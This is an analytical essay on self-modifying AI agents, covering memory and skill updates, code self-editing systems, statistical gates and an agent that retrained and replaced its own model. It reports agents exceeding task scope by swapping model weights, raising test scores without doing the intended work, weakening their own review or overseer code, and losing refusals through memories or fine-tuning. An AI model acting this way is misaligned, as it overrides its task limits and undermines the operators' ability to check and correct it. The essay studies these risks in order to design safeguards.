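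Pruning is an obvious remedy, but it can lose useful details. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) found that skill libraries grew throughout a run unless entries were deleted or merged. Deletion kept the libraries small. Merging slowed their growth but sometimes weakened or dropped details, as with notes on speeding up a calculation without losing numerical precision. The shop's agent might merge "refund broken items without a return" with "ask for a photo if the item cost over 50 euros" and drop the photo requirement.

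Luna's decline was visible only because an unmodified twin was doing the same tasks. An operator could do something similar by sending a small share of routine requests to an agent with no learned rules and comparing the results. This would cost little and would catch a broad decline that no stored case reveals, but with so few requests, a small decline would take a long time to detect.

### Does a gate beat letting everything in?

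The Harness experiment can't settle this, because it has no run in which rules took effect immediately. Nobody can reconstruct such a run from the data either, because an agent that keeps a bad rule meets different failures afterwards and writes different rules in response.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, made a similar comparison with memories of past tasks instead of rules. They tested three agents that used a small model, GPT-4o-mini, varied what each could save, and measured their success rates.

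| Agent | Saves nothing new | Saves everything | Saves what an AI reviewer approves | Saves only correct work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records | 16.9% | 13.0% | 31.4% | 38.9% |
| Driving | 40.5% | 32.5% | 37.0% | 50.9% |
| Network security | 60.3% | 60.0% | 60.7% | 63.3% |

Saving everything was never better than saving nothing, and for two of the agents it was clearly worse. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the agents' tendency to copy the past case that looks most like the present one. A wrong answer saved to memory therefore leads to more wrong answers, which are saved in turn. Filtering helped a great deal, but the best filter, which stood in for a careful human reviewer, checked each result against an answer key. The shop has no answer key for refund disputes, so the AI reviewer is the realistic option, and with the driving agent it did worse than saving nothing.

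Skills seem to follow the same pattern. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, an agent that kept every skill improved for a few rounds and then collapsed, while a gated agent improved in every round and reached 72.0%. *GRASP* (2026) added one gate to five existing methods for self-improving agents. All five improved on the kind of medical task the gate tested, by between 1.6 and 15.0 points, but the average change on unfamiliar tasks was −0.1. A gate protects and improves performance on the kind of task it tests, and an operator shouldn't expect much from it on other tasks.

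### Memories that were never meant as rules

The Harness tests only the rules that the agent submits. Most memories are records of what happened, and these can change behaviour as much as rules can.

One example is the coding agent whose refusals Shao and colleagues measured. After it had saved lessons from ordinary programming work, it complied with 20.6% of requests for harmful code, up from 0.6%. This rise was smaller than the fall in refusals because the agent neither refused nor succeeded in a quarter of cases. In another experiment, the researchers wrote histories for 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each showing which past actions had earned good feedback, and then gave seven models a new request. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated the rewarded action against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. One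 medical agent, whose history favoured reassurance, suggested deep breathing to a user with a gunshot wound. No model did anything unsafe without the histories, which is good evidence that the memories caused the behaviour. But the researchers designed the histories to elicit it, so the 60% figure is a poor guide to how often it would happen in ordinary use.

The better evidence on ordinary use comes from *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers let office agents build up memories from thousands of harmless messages, froze the memory at intervals, and gave each frozen copy the same 40 test requests. Keeping the requests fixed matters because a real mailbox can become more sensitive over time, which would make any agent look worse. They counted a failure only if the agent handled the same request safely without memory. With memory systems that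 searched widely through past messages, the failure rate rose to between 30% and 50% in the two simulated offices. With systems that favoured recent messages, it often stayed between 10% and 20%. These rates are high because the researchers chose requests that had caused trouble in a pilot, but the rate also rose over time on a random set of requests.

In one failure, two emails promised severance of £15,000 to one employee and £25,000 to another. Neither email contained an error, and nobody had written a rule about severance, but the agent's memory system summarised the emails as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent answered £20,000.

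Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested agents that work directly on a user's computer and keep their memories as text files. Such an agent might write itself a note on how to run a routine health check, follow the note weeks later, and expose passwords in the output. This happened more often when the memory held more unrelated material, in all seven combinations of model and software they tried, and no agent flagged the problem.

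Even a correct memory can worsen an agent's choices on tasks to which it is irrelevant. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models stored facts about a user's character, such as impatience or thrift, and then set them professional tasks unrelated to those traits. The settings the models chose when using tools got worse in 38% to 83% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 12% when the memories were neutral.

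Simple defences help only partly. Shao and colleagues told their agents to treat memories as references, not rules. This raised the coding agent's refusal rate to 66.9%, reversing little more than a quarter of the earlier drop. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that checks what the agent has retrieved before the agent answers. It caught 97% to 98% of the failures, but its overall accuracy scores imply that about half of its alarms were false. That would be tolerable if an alarm only made the agent answer without its memory, but much less so if every alarm went to a person.

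### Why deleting the text may not be enough

People usually defend text updates on the grounds that they are easy to reverse. In *Layered Mutability*, Krti Tallam tested this on an agent with a written description of its character. The original description called for careful answers that admit uncertainty, and an edited version called for short, decisive ones. While the edited version was in use, simulated users repeatedly asked for speed, and the agent saved memories of these exchanges. Tallam then restored the original description but left the memories in place.

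A second model scored the agent's answers from 1 to 7 for the decisive style, on five tasks such as what to do about a suspicious payment. The score was 2.0 under the original description and 7.0 under the edited one, with or without the memories. After the restoration it was 5.4, so the share of the change that survived was

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

This is a small experiment, with one family of models and five tasks, and it lacks an important comparison with an agent that built up its memories under the original description. The users had asked for speed and told the agent to remember it, so a careful agent might have saved much the same notes. The result therefore does not establish that the edit affected the agent's memories. But it shows that memories can outweigh the description an agent is supposed to follow, so restoring the description file alone is an unreliable rollback.

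Restoring the memories as well is difficult because an agent can derive new memories from faulty ones. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a travel agent that stored another user's correction, which named the airline as Qantas instead of ANA. The agent then rewrote its summary of the trip to match. One repair method removed the summary but missed the original memory. Another corrected the immediate answer but left the faulty summary, so the mistake came back. A full reset removed the error along with all 12 of the agent's active memories.

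Tracing every descendant of a memory requires a record of where each memory came from. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that systems that condense many records into one summary have often already destroyed that information. Even when the record exists, deletion can erase much more than the forgotten messages. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that deletes everything derived from a forgotten message. When the agent summarised whole conversations, forgetting 1% of the messages erased 73.0% of the derived memories. When it summarised four messages at a time, the loss was 3.8%. An operator who wants a workable rollback should therefore have the agent summarise only a few messages at a time from the start.

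Prevention also seems to work better than repair. *When Self-Evolution Backfires* tested repair by removing every harmful skill and everything descended from it from the collapsed library, using information that a real operator would not have. The cleaned-up agent still finished 15.3 points behind the gated one. Part of that gap probably comes from good skills that the gated agent went on to learn, which removing harmful skills could not supply.

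### Is a stored text data or logic?

Chen and colleagues use the example "for this user, choose the fastest option even if it costs more". This sentence is an unverified claim on a web page, but it is a preference in the agent's long-term memory, and in a standing workflow it could determine purchases for months. Because the wording is the same in each case, a gate that sorts updates by their text alone will misclassify some of them.

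Ordinary software has a version of this problem (a data file caused the CrowdStrike outage of 2024), but programmers can at least separate the files a program reads from the code it runs. A language model takes in instructions and data as one stream of text. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes changing the model so that it marks data by rotating the numbers that represent it, and can learn to tell data from instructions. This might help with the sentence about fragile goods in the supplier's catalogue, since the shop knows that a catalogue is data. It would not help with the agent's own notes, because the agent saves them to influence what it does later.

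A text should face the same tests as a rule if it changes how the agent treats cases other than the one it describes. The note about parcel 4471 did this once it became grounds for paying the next claimant. This criterion is more useful than calling a text logic whenever removing it would change the agent's behaviour. That would make every order record logic, since the agent pays a refund partly because the record shows a purchase.

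An operator can check this directly by running a fixed set of unrelated requests with and without the entry, much as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did with whole memories. Before a record takes on a broader role, Chen and colleagues would also require that someone has authorised that role, that the evidence against it is still available, and that the record can still be traced to its source. Doing all this for every note an agent saves would be impractical.

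Restricting where each text can be used takes less work. The shop could let the agent retrieve notes about a customer only in that customer's conversations, and accept only numbers in the catalogue's price field. Anything the agent can retrieve for everyone would then have to pass the gate for logic. "Ms Berg prefers email" would count as data, and "customers with missing parcels like a prompt refund" as logic, even if the agent saved both in the same file. Any summary that draws on several customers' records would also count as logic, which would have stopped the severance figure from reaching the third employee untested.

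## Logic updates: agents that rewrite their own code

A program that rewrites its own code needs a rule for deciding which rewrites to keep. The Gödel machine uses a very strict rule that requires proof. In *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), the machine starts with two programs. One acts in the world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function, which is a formula for the reward the machine should maximise.

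The proof searcher looks for a replacement program along with a proof that

utility(switch to the replacement now) > utility(keep the present program).

The machine runs the replacement when it finds such a pair. Keeping the present program means continuing to search, so the right-hand side already includes the value of any better rewrite the search might find later. Schmidhuber therefore calls each change globally optimal. The proof must also account for all later rewrites, so the design needs no separate rule for edits to the proof searcher. The machine may replace its utility function, but only if the replacement scores as an improvement under the old one.

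This guarantee depends on the axioms being correct, and the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove with the time and memory it has. Schmidhuber replies that humans can't do much about unprovable improvements either. But engineers routinely adopt unproved improvements by trying them out. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that even a seemingly obvious improvement to a coding agent, such as a tool for running tests, has effects that depend on how the underlying model learned to work. A tool tuned to one setup may confuse an agent in another. Nobody has axioms from which to prove these effects, so later systems test their changes instead. Schmidhuber had also done this in the 1990s, with an algorithm that undid self-modifications unless rewards had since come in faster.

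### Keeping what scores well

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple agent, the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. The model's weights never change. The system then repeats five steps:

1. It keeps an archive of working versions and their test scores.
2. It picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring versions with high scores and few descendants. Every version keeps some chance of selection.
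3. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes one new feature, and writes it into its own code to produce a child.
4. The child attempts ten benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising versions go on to a set of 200.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The last rule is lax because a weaker version can still lead to a better one. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored below their own parents, and a stricter rule would have discarded them. A lax rule does no harm in an archive, where no customer depends on any version, but a live system needs a separate and much stricter rule for release.

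After 80 rounds and about two weeks, the score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. A separate run on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. Most of the changes were sensible engineering, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it, or making several attempts and choosing the best. The changes also helped models that were not used in the search. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

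Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) report in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* that their agent's score on 50 SWE-bench Verified questions rose from 17% to 53% over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000. The best version so far always writes the next one. Accuracy counts for half of a version's rating, and cost and speed for a quarter each. The score fell from 44% to 27% in round 13, then reached 53% in round 14. Tasks had a five-minute limit, and much of the early gain came from editing files faster.

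These scores are now dated, and Razzhigaev and colleagues note that SWE-bench Verified no longer reliably separates the leading coding systems. The experiments remain useful because they show how much a test score can overstate a self-modifying agent's ability. The best Darwin Gödel Machine agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about 14% on both, so nearly a third of the apparent gain disappeared. Luck probably explains this, because a score on 50 tasks has a standard error of six or seven percentage points and the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. The 53% in the other experiment is likewise the best of 16 measurements, although a rise from 17% is too large to be luck alone.

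In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) try to recover some of the rigour of proof by requiring a statistical certificate of improvement for each change and limiting the total chance of error across all attempts in a run. If an agent tries 80 useless edits and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, about four will pass. Keeping the chance of even one false success below 5% would require a standard about 80 times stricter for each edit. With a stricter standard, the system rejects more real improvements or needs more testing to confirm them.

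More careful statistics do not help if the test measures the wrong thing. In some runs, the agent raised its score without doing the intended work. Both experiments also selected for coding ability, so an edit that made the agent less safe without lowering its score could have survived. Robeyns and colleagues suggest adding safety tests to the benchmark set, which would help with the dangers those tests cover.

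*The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) describes a newer approach in which the evaluation gets harder as the agent improves. This should keep the agent from running out of things to learn, but it makes scores from different rounds hard to compare. An operator who wants to detect regressions would still need a fixed set of old tasks.

### Gates for changes to a working agent

The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes newer systems that separate proposing a change from releasing the resulting agent. In *Self-Harness* (2026), the system kept an agent's code edits only if they passed validation, and an agent using the model GLM-5 improved from 46.1% to 57.0%.

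*HarnessX* (2026) uses a gate that rejects any edit that makes the agent fail a task it had previously solved. A task counts as solved if the agent succeeds at least once in two tries. On one benchmark, five similar edits passed in a row and the sixth set off a drop of 14.0%, although no single edit had broken the rule. The earlier edits had interacted in ways too small for the gate to detect. Allowing two tries makes this kind of miss more likely. If an agent's success rate on a task falls from 95% to 80%, its chance of failing both tries rises only from 0.25% to 4%.

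In *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026) propose an admission rule that uses fresh, independent test data, and derive a limit on how much an agent can forget if its past regressions stay within set budgets. Unlike a series of separate passes and failures, budgets at least make the accumulated loss visible.

### MOSS: from a failed conversation to a new version

In *MOSS*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply self-editing to OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people use through chat services such as Slack and Discord. They argue that changing notes and prompts cannot fix some faults. For example, if the code delivers a message to the wrong conversation, no instruction to the model will correct it.

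In MOSS, a scheduled scan rates recent conversations and adds the weak passages to a batch, which closes at eight passages by default. Users can also flag bad answers. Once someone starts a repair, MOSS calls an outside coding agent to find the likely cause and write a plan. The plan must pass a review before the coding agent changes anything, and a second review compares the finished edit with the plan.

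MOSS then builds the new version and runs it several times on each failed task, in temporary containers cut off from the live system and the user's data. An AI evaluator grades the results against a fixed list of criteria, and a final stage decides whether to stop or try again. If several rounds bring no further gain, MOSS treats the best result so far as finished, even though it may still have the fault it was meant to fix.

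The new version waits until the user approves it. A program outside the agent's container then stops the old version, starts the new one and checks it every five seconds for up to 90 seconds. If the new version passes three checks in a row, the change becomes permanent. Otherwise the program restores the last version known to work. The user's conversations, memories and passwords are stored separately, so they survive the swap.

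Lonkar would add a canary release after an update passes its tests and before it becomes permanent, but MOSS has none. Cai and colleagues explain that each assistant is a single instance tied to its own stored data, so running two versions side by side would require careful routing of conversations or moving the data between versions. That is a fair reason, but the health checks are a poor substitute because they establish only that the program is running and responding. A refund routine that paid every claim would pass them in about fifteen seconds, and the automatic rollback covers only that window. Rollback also leaves in place any bad memories the new version has saved.

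The MOSS trials replay only tasks the agent failed, whereas the Harness's admission gate also replays some past successes. A repair could therefore pass every MOSS trial and still break something the user relies on. The user might catch this before approving it, since the plans and edits are open to inspection, but few users of a chat assistant will read its source code. Users also usually approve by telling the agent, which issues the command for them. A confirmation button that the agent cannot press would be safer.

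In a case study, MOSS raised an agent's average score on four tasks from 0.25 to 0.61 with one edit that added 177 lines of code. The same four tasks served as the failure batch and the final test, and the researchers had the system approve the change automatically. The result therefore shows that the full update process works and can fix the problems it is given, but it provides no evidence about side effects or users' judgement. Two of the tasks were the same problem in Chinese and English, and the repaired agent scored 0.46 on one and 0.90 on the other, which suggests that the fix was far from reliable.

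### Ouroboros: 1,085 changes in 161 days

The *Ouroboros* agent Hope changes itself far more often and decides for itself which changes to pursue. Between February and 6 August 2026, it communicated with about 3,600 people through seven channels, including voice calls and email. Over those 161 days it recorded 1,085 changes to its own code, about one every three and a half hours, and wrote 94.2% of them itself. People could suggest changes, but public messages could not directly trigger a code change or a restart.

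Each edit must pass review before it is committed, or saved in the code's version history. A program runs some basic checks and computes a fingerprint of the proposed edit. A panel of AI models then reviews the edit against a written constitution, which the agent cannot delete or replace wholesale. If too few reviewers respond, the edit cannot pass. After the review, the program computes the fingerprint again and abandons the commit if anything has changed. This prevents an agent from submitting one edit for review and saving another. Restoring an earlier reviewed version needs no new review.

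Razzhigaev and colleagues describe two repairs that Hope made to its own code. After people noticed that it sometimes sent the same message twice, Hope traced the fault and added a guard against duplicates. Hope also found that its in-depth code reviews were failing because they included more text than the model could take in, so it rewrote the program that assembles this material to put the most connected files first. The second repair was useful, but it also changed what later reviews examine, and a harmful edit in a little-connected file might now be easier to miss. An operator should treat such a repair as a change to the checks, even though it looks like routine maintenance.

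The reviewers' high block rate is encouraging, but an agent can revise a blocked edit and try again. If a panel has an independent 5% chance of missing a particular flaw on each attempt, the flaw has a 40% chance of getting through within ten attempts. Hope's register lists 40 kinds of recurring fault, which came back 659 times in total.

No recorded episode involved resistance to shutdown. That is somewhat reassuring, but Hope is a single agent, and the deployment figures don't include how many approved edits later caused harm. The system solved 86.97% of trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, but its benchmark results can't show whether its self-edits are safe, because the researchers switched off self-editing for all the benchmark runs.

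### How much freedom can the test data support?

All these systems judge one edit at a time. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) instead consider everything an agent could turn itself into, and ask when test results can still support a guarantee. They use a standard measure of flexibility, the VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases that a family of decision rules can label in every possible way.

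Suppose the online shop's agent separates honest refund claims from fraudulent ones using only the order's value. A rule based on a polynomial of degree *d* can switch between the two verdicts up to *d* times as the value rises, and the family of such rules has VC dimension *d* + 1. At degree 19, some rule in the family will fit any 20 past claims of different values perfectly, even if their labels are random. A perfect score on those claims is therefore no evidence that the rule will judge the next one correctly. In Wang and colleagues' example, an agent raises the degree by one whenever this improves its own measure of success. Each increase looks justified, but without a cap on the degree, the family's capacity grows without limit.

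Their theorem concerns the set of all rules the agent could reach by following its own policy for self-modification. Learning guarantees survive if and only if

VC(all reachable rules) ≤ *K* for some finite *K*.

A guarantee here means that some number of examples is enough for the agent to do nearly as well as the best rule in the set, with high probability, whatever distribution the cases come from. The proof applies classical results about VC dimension to the whole reachable set. Checking each version separately would not be enough, because a family with only one rule has VC dimension zero, but an agent that can move freely between such families can reach every rule.

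Wang and colleagues turn this into two gates. The validation gate accepts a new version only if, on a separate set of test cases,

error(new) ≤ error(old) − (2ε + τ).

The capacity gate requires every rule available to the new version to belong to a family, chosen in advance, with VC dimension at most *K*. The term ε bounds how far any rule's measured error is likely to be from its true error. Measurement may overstate the old version's error by ε and understate the new version's by ε, so the gate ignores the first 2ε of any measured gain. With high probability, every accepted edit then cuts the true error by at least τ. If the error starts at 0.30, the best rule in the family has an error of 0.10 and τ is 0.02, the gate can accept at most ten edits.

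Because ε covers every rule in the family at once, the agent may try any number of candidates on the same test cases, provided that nobody used those cases to choose the family or the thresholds. Lonkar's method needs new cases after a revision. The two-gate method avoids that expense but demands a great deal of data at the start. Apart from a constant factor,

ε ≈ √((*K* + ln(1/δ)) / *n*),

where *n* is the number of test cases and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Take the constant as 1, *K* as 20 and δ as 0.05. With 10,000 test cases, a new version must cut the measured error by about 0.10 plus τ. With the 200 tasks in the Darwin Gödel Machine's largest test, it must cut the error by 0.68 plus τ, which neither of the 2025 coding agents came close to doing.

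For real agents, *K* is also far above 20. Any computer program has a finite length, and the family of all programs up to *b* bits long has VC dimension at most *b*, so a finite cap always exists, but it may be too high to be useful. Hope's 175,755 lines of code, at around 40 characters a line, come to about 56 million bits. If *K* is 56 million, reducing ε to 0.05 would take more than 20 billion test cases. The true capacity of the agents Hope could become may be much lower, but nobody has a good way to calculate it, which Wang and colleagues call the key open problem in practice.

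The guarantee also assumes that test cases are independent samples from a world that stays the same. Refund fraud breaks this assumption because fraudsters adapt once the shop changes its routine. Wang and colleagues analyse changes to one part of the learner at a time, and an agent that changes several parts would need a cap on everything it could reach by combining those changes. An agent that loses the guarantee may still do well. Wang and colleagues point out that large neural networks often do well on new cases despite their enormous capacity. The theorem is best taken as a warning that passed tests become weaker evidence if the agent's freedom to change itself grows faster than the supply of test data.

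Both gates work only if the agent cannot weaken them. Schmidhuber's machine could safely rewrite its own proof searcher because the proof had to cover the consequences of the rewrite. A gate based on tests has no such protection. Wang and colleagues would therefore make the test gate unchangeable, enforce it from outside the agent, or require every edit to it to pass another gate, which would also need protection. Existing systems handle this problem in quite different ways.

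| System | Outside the code the agent edits | Within reach of its edits |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The archive and the choice of parents | The agent's tools and working methods |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | The rule for choosing the best version | The AI overseer that can stop a runaway agent |
| MOSS | The program that swaps and restores versions | The assistant's message routing and other control code |
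| Ouroboros | The emergency stop and the spending limit | The review code, if the owner allows edits to protected files |

Robeyns and colleagues' arrangement is the weakest, because an edit that disabled the overseer could raise the agent's rating by saving time and money. The strength of Ouroboros's arrangement depends on its owner's settings. In its most permissive mode, the panel that reviews an edit to the review code runs the code that the edit would replace.

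## Model swaps: a coding agent that retrained and replaced its own model

The Darwin Gödel Machine and MOSS rewrite the code around a model without changing its weights. An agent with access to the weights may change those instead, even during routine maintenance. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026 by the AI security company Irregular, describes a coding agent whose only task was to fix an application's wrong answers. The agent retrained the model behind the application and deployed the new version. The agent ran on the same model, so it also replaced its own.

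### One model in two roles

Irregular used an open-weights model, which anyone can download, run and alter. One copy ran the coding agent and another ran the application. Both loaded from the same checkpoint, a saved file of the model's weights, so replacing that file would change both.

The application translated ordinary English into kelp, a query language that Irregular made up. For example, a request for a new column holding each rating minus 1.09 should produce

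`kelp.alter(table='rows').derive(rating_new=rating - 1.09)`

The application scored 0% on queries that Irregular had held out for testing, so any later success had to come from something the agent changed.

Irregular told the agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The instruction did not mention training, weights or deployment. The agent had access to the application's code, some evaluation tools, training software and the model's weights, and it could deploy a new version of the model. It decided that the shared model was the source of the problem, fine-tuned it (trained it further on chosen examples) and replaced it. Any coding agent started afterwards would run on the new weights. The agent could have changed the surrounding software instead, perhaps by adding examples of kelp to the application's prompt.

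Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had training tools and access to the weights, and less likely when Irregular gave them a clear way to fix the application itself. Capable models proposed fine-tuning even when nothing in the task or the code hinted at it. Irregular describes completing the whole replacement as "less reliable", but its summary gives no success rate. The experiment therefore shows that an ordinary repair can end in a model swap, but not how often. Completing the swap is an engineering problem, and agents are quickly getting better at solving such problems.

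The agent could have done this without wanting to change itself. Fine-tuning is a standard way to teach a model an unfamiliar format, and a human engineer might have chosen it too. But unlike the agent, an engineer would probably have asked who else was using the model, and would not have been changed by the swap.

Irregular also demonstrated two side effects. A retrained model could memorise sensitive information and repeat it later, even when it no longer had access to the source, and retraining by an agent removed a refusal the model had learned. Both changes affected every service and coding agent that shared the model. In the online shop, a coding agent might train the model on complaint records it is allowed to read. The customer agent, which isn't allowed to read them, could then repeat them to a stranger. The database's access controls wouldn't prevent this because the customer agent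 wouldn't need to query the database.

### Permission to train and permission to deploy

Suppose the shop's engineers let the coding agent start training jobs because it prepares experimental models for them. They also let it deploy software because it fixes small bugs every day. Each permission is sensible, but together they allow the agent to replace the model that serves every customer, which nobody at the shop decided to permit. An access system that checks one action at a time will approve every step.

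The shop could let the agent train models and deploy code but have its servers load only checkpoints that someone else has approved. Accountants separate duties in a similar way, so that a clerk who adds a supplier can't also approve payments to it. Irregular recommends controls on whether a task's scope includes changing the model, and on how the resulting model is evaluated and approved. The second control is more important because it still works if the agent misunderstands its task.

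Taking away the agent's training tools would help but would not prevent every change to the weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), an open model with 27 billion parameters edited its own weights without a training run and gained 6.6 points. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) extends the method from mathematics to agents that act in a simulated environment, where the edited agent completed more tasks in fewer steps and at lower cost. A rule that applies only to training jobs would miss both. It is safer to put the gate where a server loads the weights, since every change has to pass through that point, however it was made.

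### Why nobody can review the change by reading it

A programmer could read MOSS's repair in an afternoon. The difference between two checkpoints is harder to review because it is a list of millions or billions of numbers. None of these numbers has a meaning on its own, because each contributes to many answers in combination with the rest.

The size of a change to a model's weights doesn't help much in judging its effect either. *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edit a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. Astra changed about 0.016% of the weights, or roughly 128,000 out of 800 million, and the model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

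Even the score was easy to misread. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) explains that the original model repeated itself until it ran out of space on 93% of the problems, and that the edit cut this to 33.1%. With its long-form reasoning switched off, the unedited model already scored between 44% and 52%. The edit had mostly stopped the model from repeating itself, which neither the weights nor the headline score would have shown.

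*Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) describes a partial exception, in which a coding agent added new components to a small model behind gates that stay at exactly zero unless a trigger appears. On unrelated text, the altered model computes the same thing as the original. A reviewer who can confirm how the gates work has a good reason to retest less than after ordinary fine-tuning, which has no such gates to inspect. But the same structure could hide a fault, because tests that never include the trigger would miss it.

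### Narrow training can have broad effects

The main reason to retest a whole model after a small change is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began praising dictators and recommending crimes in answer to questions unrelated to programming. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control experiment in which the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The model had apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that would hand over such code without a warning.

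The original model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% of the time on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. At 6%, a reviewer who drew 20 answers at random would have a 29% chance of seeing no misaligned ones. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the damage was broad but uneven across questions, and that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could help predict how badly it would answer afterwards. If that holds up, certifiers could use it to choose questions that are more likely to reveal misalignment.

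Fine-tuning can weaken a model's other abilities too. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice. Its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traces the effect to a pattern of internal activity that exists before fine-tuning and that four unrelated kinds of bad training data share. Blocking the pattern in the model's activity during training cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to an untouched model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. But blocking the same pattern in the weight updates made almost no difference, which suggests that a certifier would learn more from watching the model run than from studying how its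 weights changed. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *An Emergent Mirage* that previously reported internal signs of misalignment did not consistently match the models' behavior, which is another reason for caution about reading the weights.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, with greater severity in larger models. Models usually learned the target task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of the task performance. Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. Others had seen models recover quickly after a little corrective training, but in Rao and colleagues' experiments this recovery largely vanished once they controlled for answer length.

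These findings are a good reason not to expect every retrained model to turn malicious, but they are less reassuring about an agent like Irregular's. Such an agent has to make an application give correct answers, so it has an incentive to keep training while its score rises, and nobody has told it to check for anything else. If a swap goes wrong, Rao and colleagues' result suggests that restoring the old weights is safer than trying to train the fault away.

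A stronger objection is that translations into kelp are nothing like insecure code. Emergent misalignment experiments mostly use data that is bad in some way, and an agent repairing a query tool has no obvious reason to collect any. This limits how far the results apply to Irregular's case. But the shop's agent might train on its best-rated conversations, some of which were rated highly because the agent gave refunds it should have denied or made up delivery dates. It would then be training on bad conduct, even if the conversations look like good customer service.

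### Checking the training data instead

Screening training data does not remove the need to retest the model, because content filters can miss examples that look harmless but still lead to harmful behaviour. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports such cases from both earlier work and its own experiments.

In those experiments, researchers trained models on false facts that looked harmless. The more a model still believed the true fact after training, the more misaligned it became. Models became less misaligned when the data described a world in which the false fact was true. Neither kind of data had visibly more harmful content than the other. A simple word-counting program could distinguish them by their wording but couldn't predict which would cause more misalignment. Standard benchmarks could still detect the misalignment after training.

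Spot checks of the training data may also miss the examples that matter most. According to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on one selected 5% of a harmful dataset produced misalignment rates of up to 60%, while a different 5% produced only 20%. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) explores predicting the outcome before training, using questions such as whether the data rewards a coherent misaligned character. Such forecasts could help operators reject the worst datasets early, but operators should still test the finished model even if the forecast is favourable.

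### What recertification would need to show

Full recertification is warranted after a model swap, even if most swaps are harmless, because nobody can tell from the weights, the training data or the intended improvement which of the old test results still hold. AIGA's rule for model swaps is therefore sound, though it doesn't specify the evidence required. The shop would need at least the following evidence.

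| Evidence | Problem it could reveal |
|---|---|
| A fingerprint of the exact weights, with a record of the parent model, the training data and who started the change | A swap that someone presented as a bug fix |
| The original safety tests and some new ones, run on both the old and new models | Lost refusals and misconduct outside the training task |
| Attempts to make the model reproduce private training data | Customer records stored in the weights |
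| Trials of every service that uses the model, with its real prompts and tools | Faults that appear only in one service |

Safety results should be reported separately for each kind of behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models and 13 training datasets for eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, and warns that two models with the same overall rate may be misaligned in entirely different ways. An average can also hide a serious fault. If one of eight behaviours rises from 0% to 16% of answers while the others stay the same, the average rises by only two percentage points. Even separate results cover only what someone thought to measure, as OpenAI found when a GPT-4o update passed its staged tests in April 2025.

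The last row of the table is easy to skip because a model that passes its own tests looks ready to use. *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (armincat, 2026) describes a comparison at the software company Funnel, which randomly assigned each new task to one of two models. GLM-5.2 answered each call more than twice as fast as Claude Opus 4.8 but made 66% more tool calls and took 14% longer to finish a task. In one run it repeated a successful database query 254 times. Some of the agent's saved instructions mentioned tables that didn't exist, and some tools were unclear about what they returned. Opus had mostly worked around these faults, so nobody had needed to fix them. People chose the models here, but a swap by an agent would expose the same kind of hidden dependence, and could expose it in several services at once if they shared the model.

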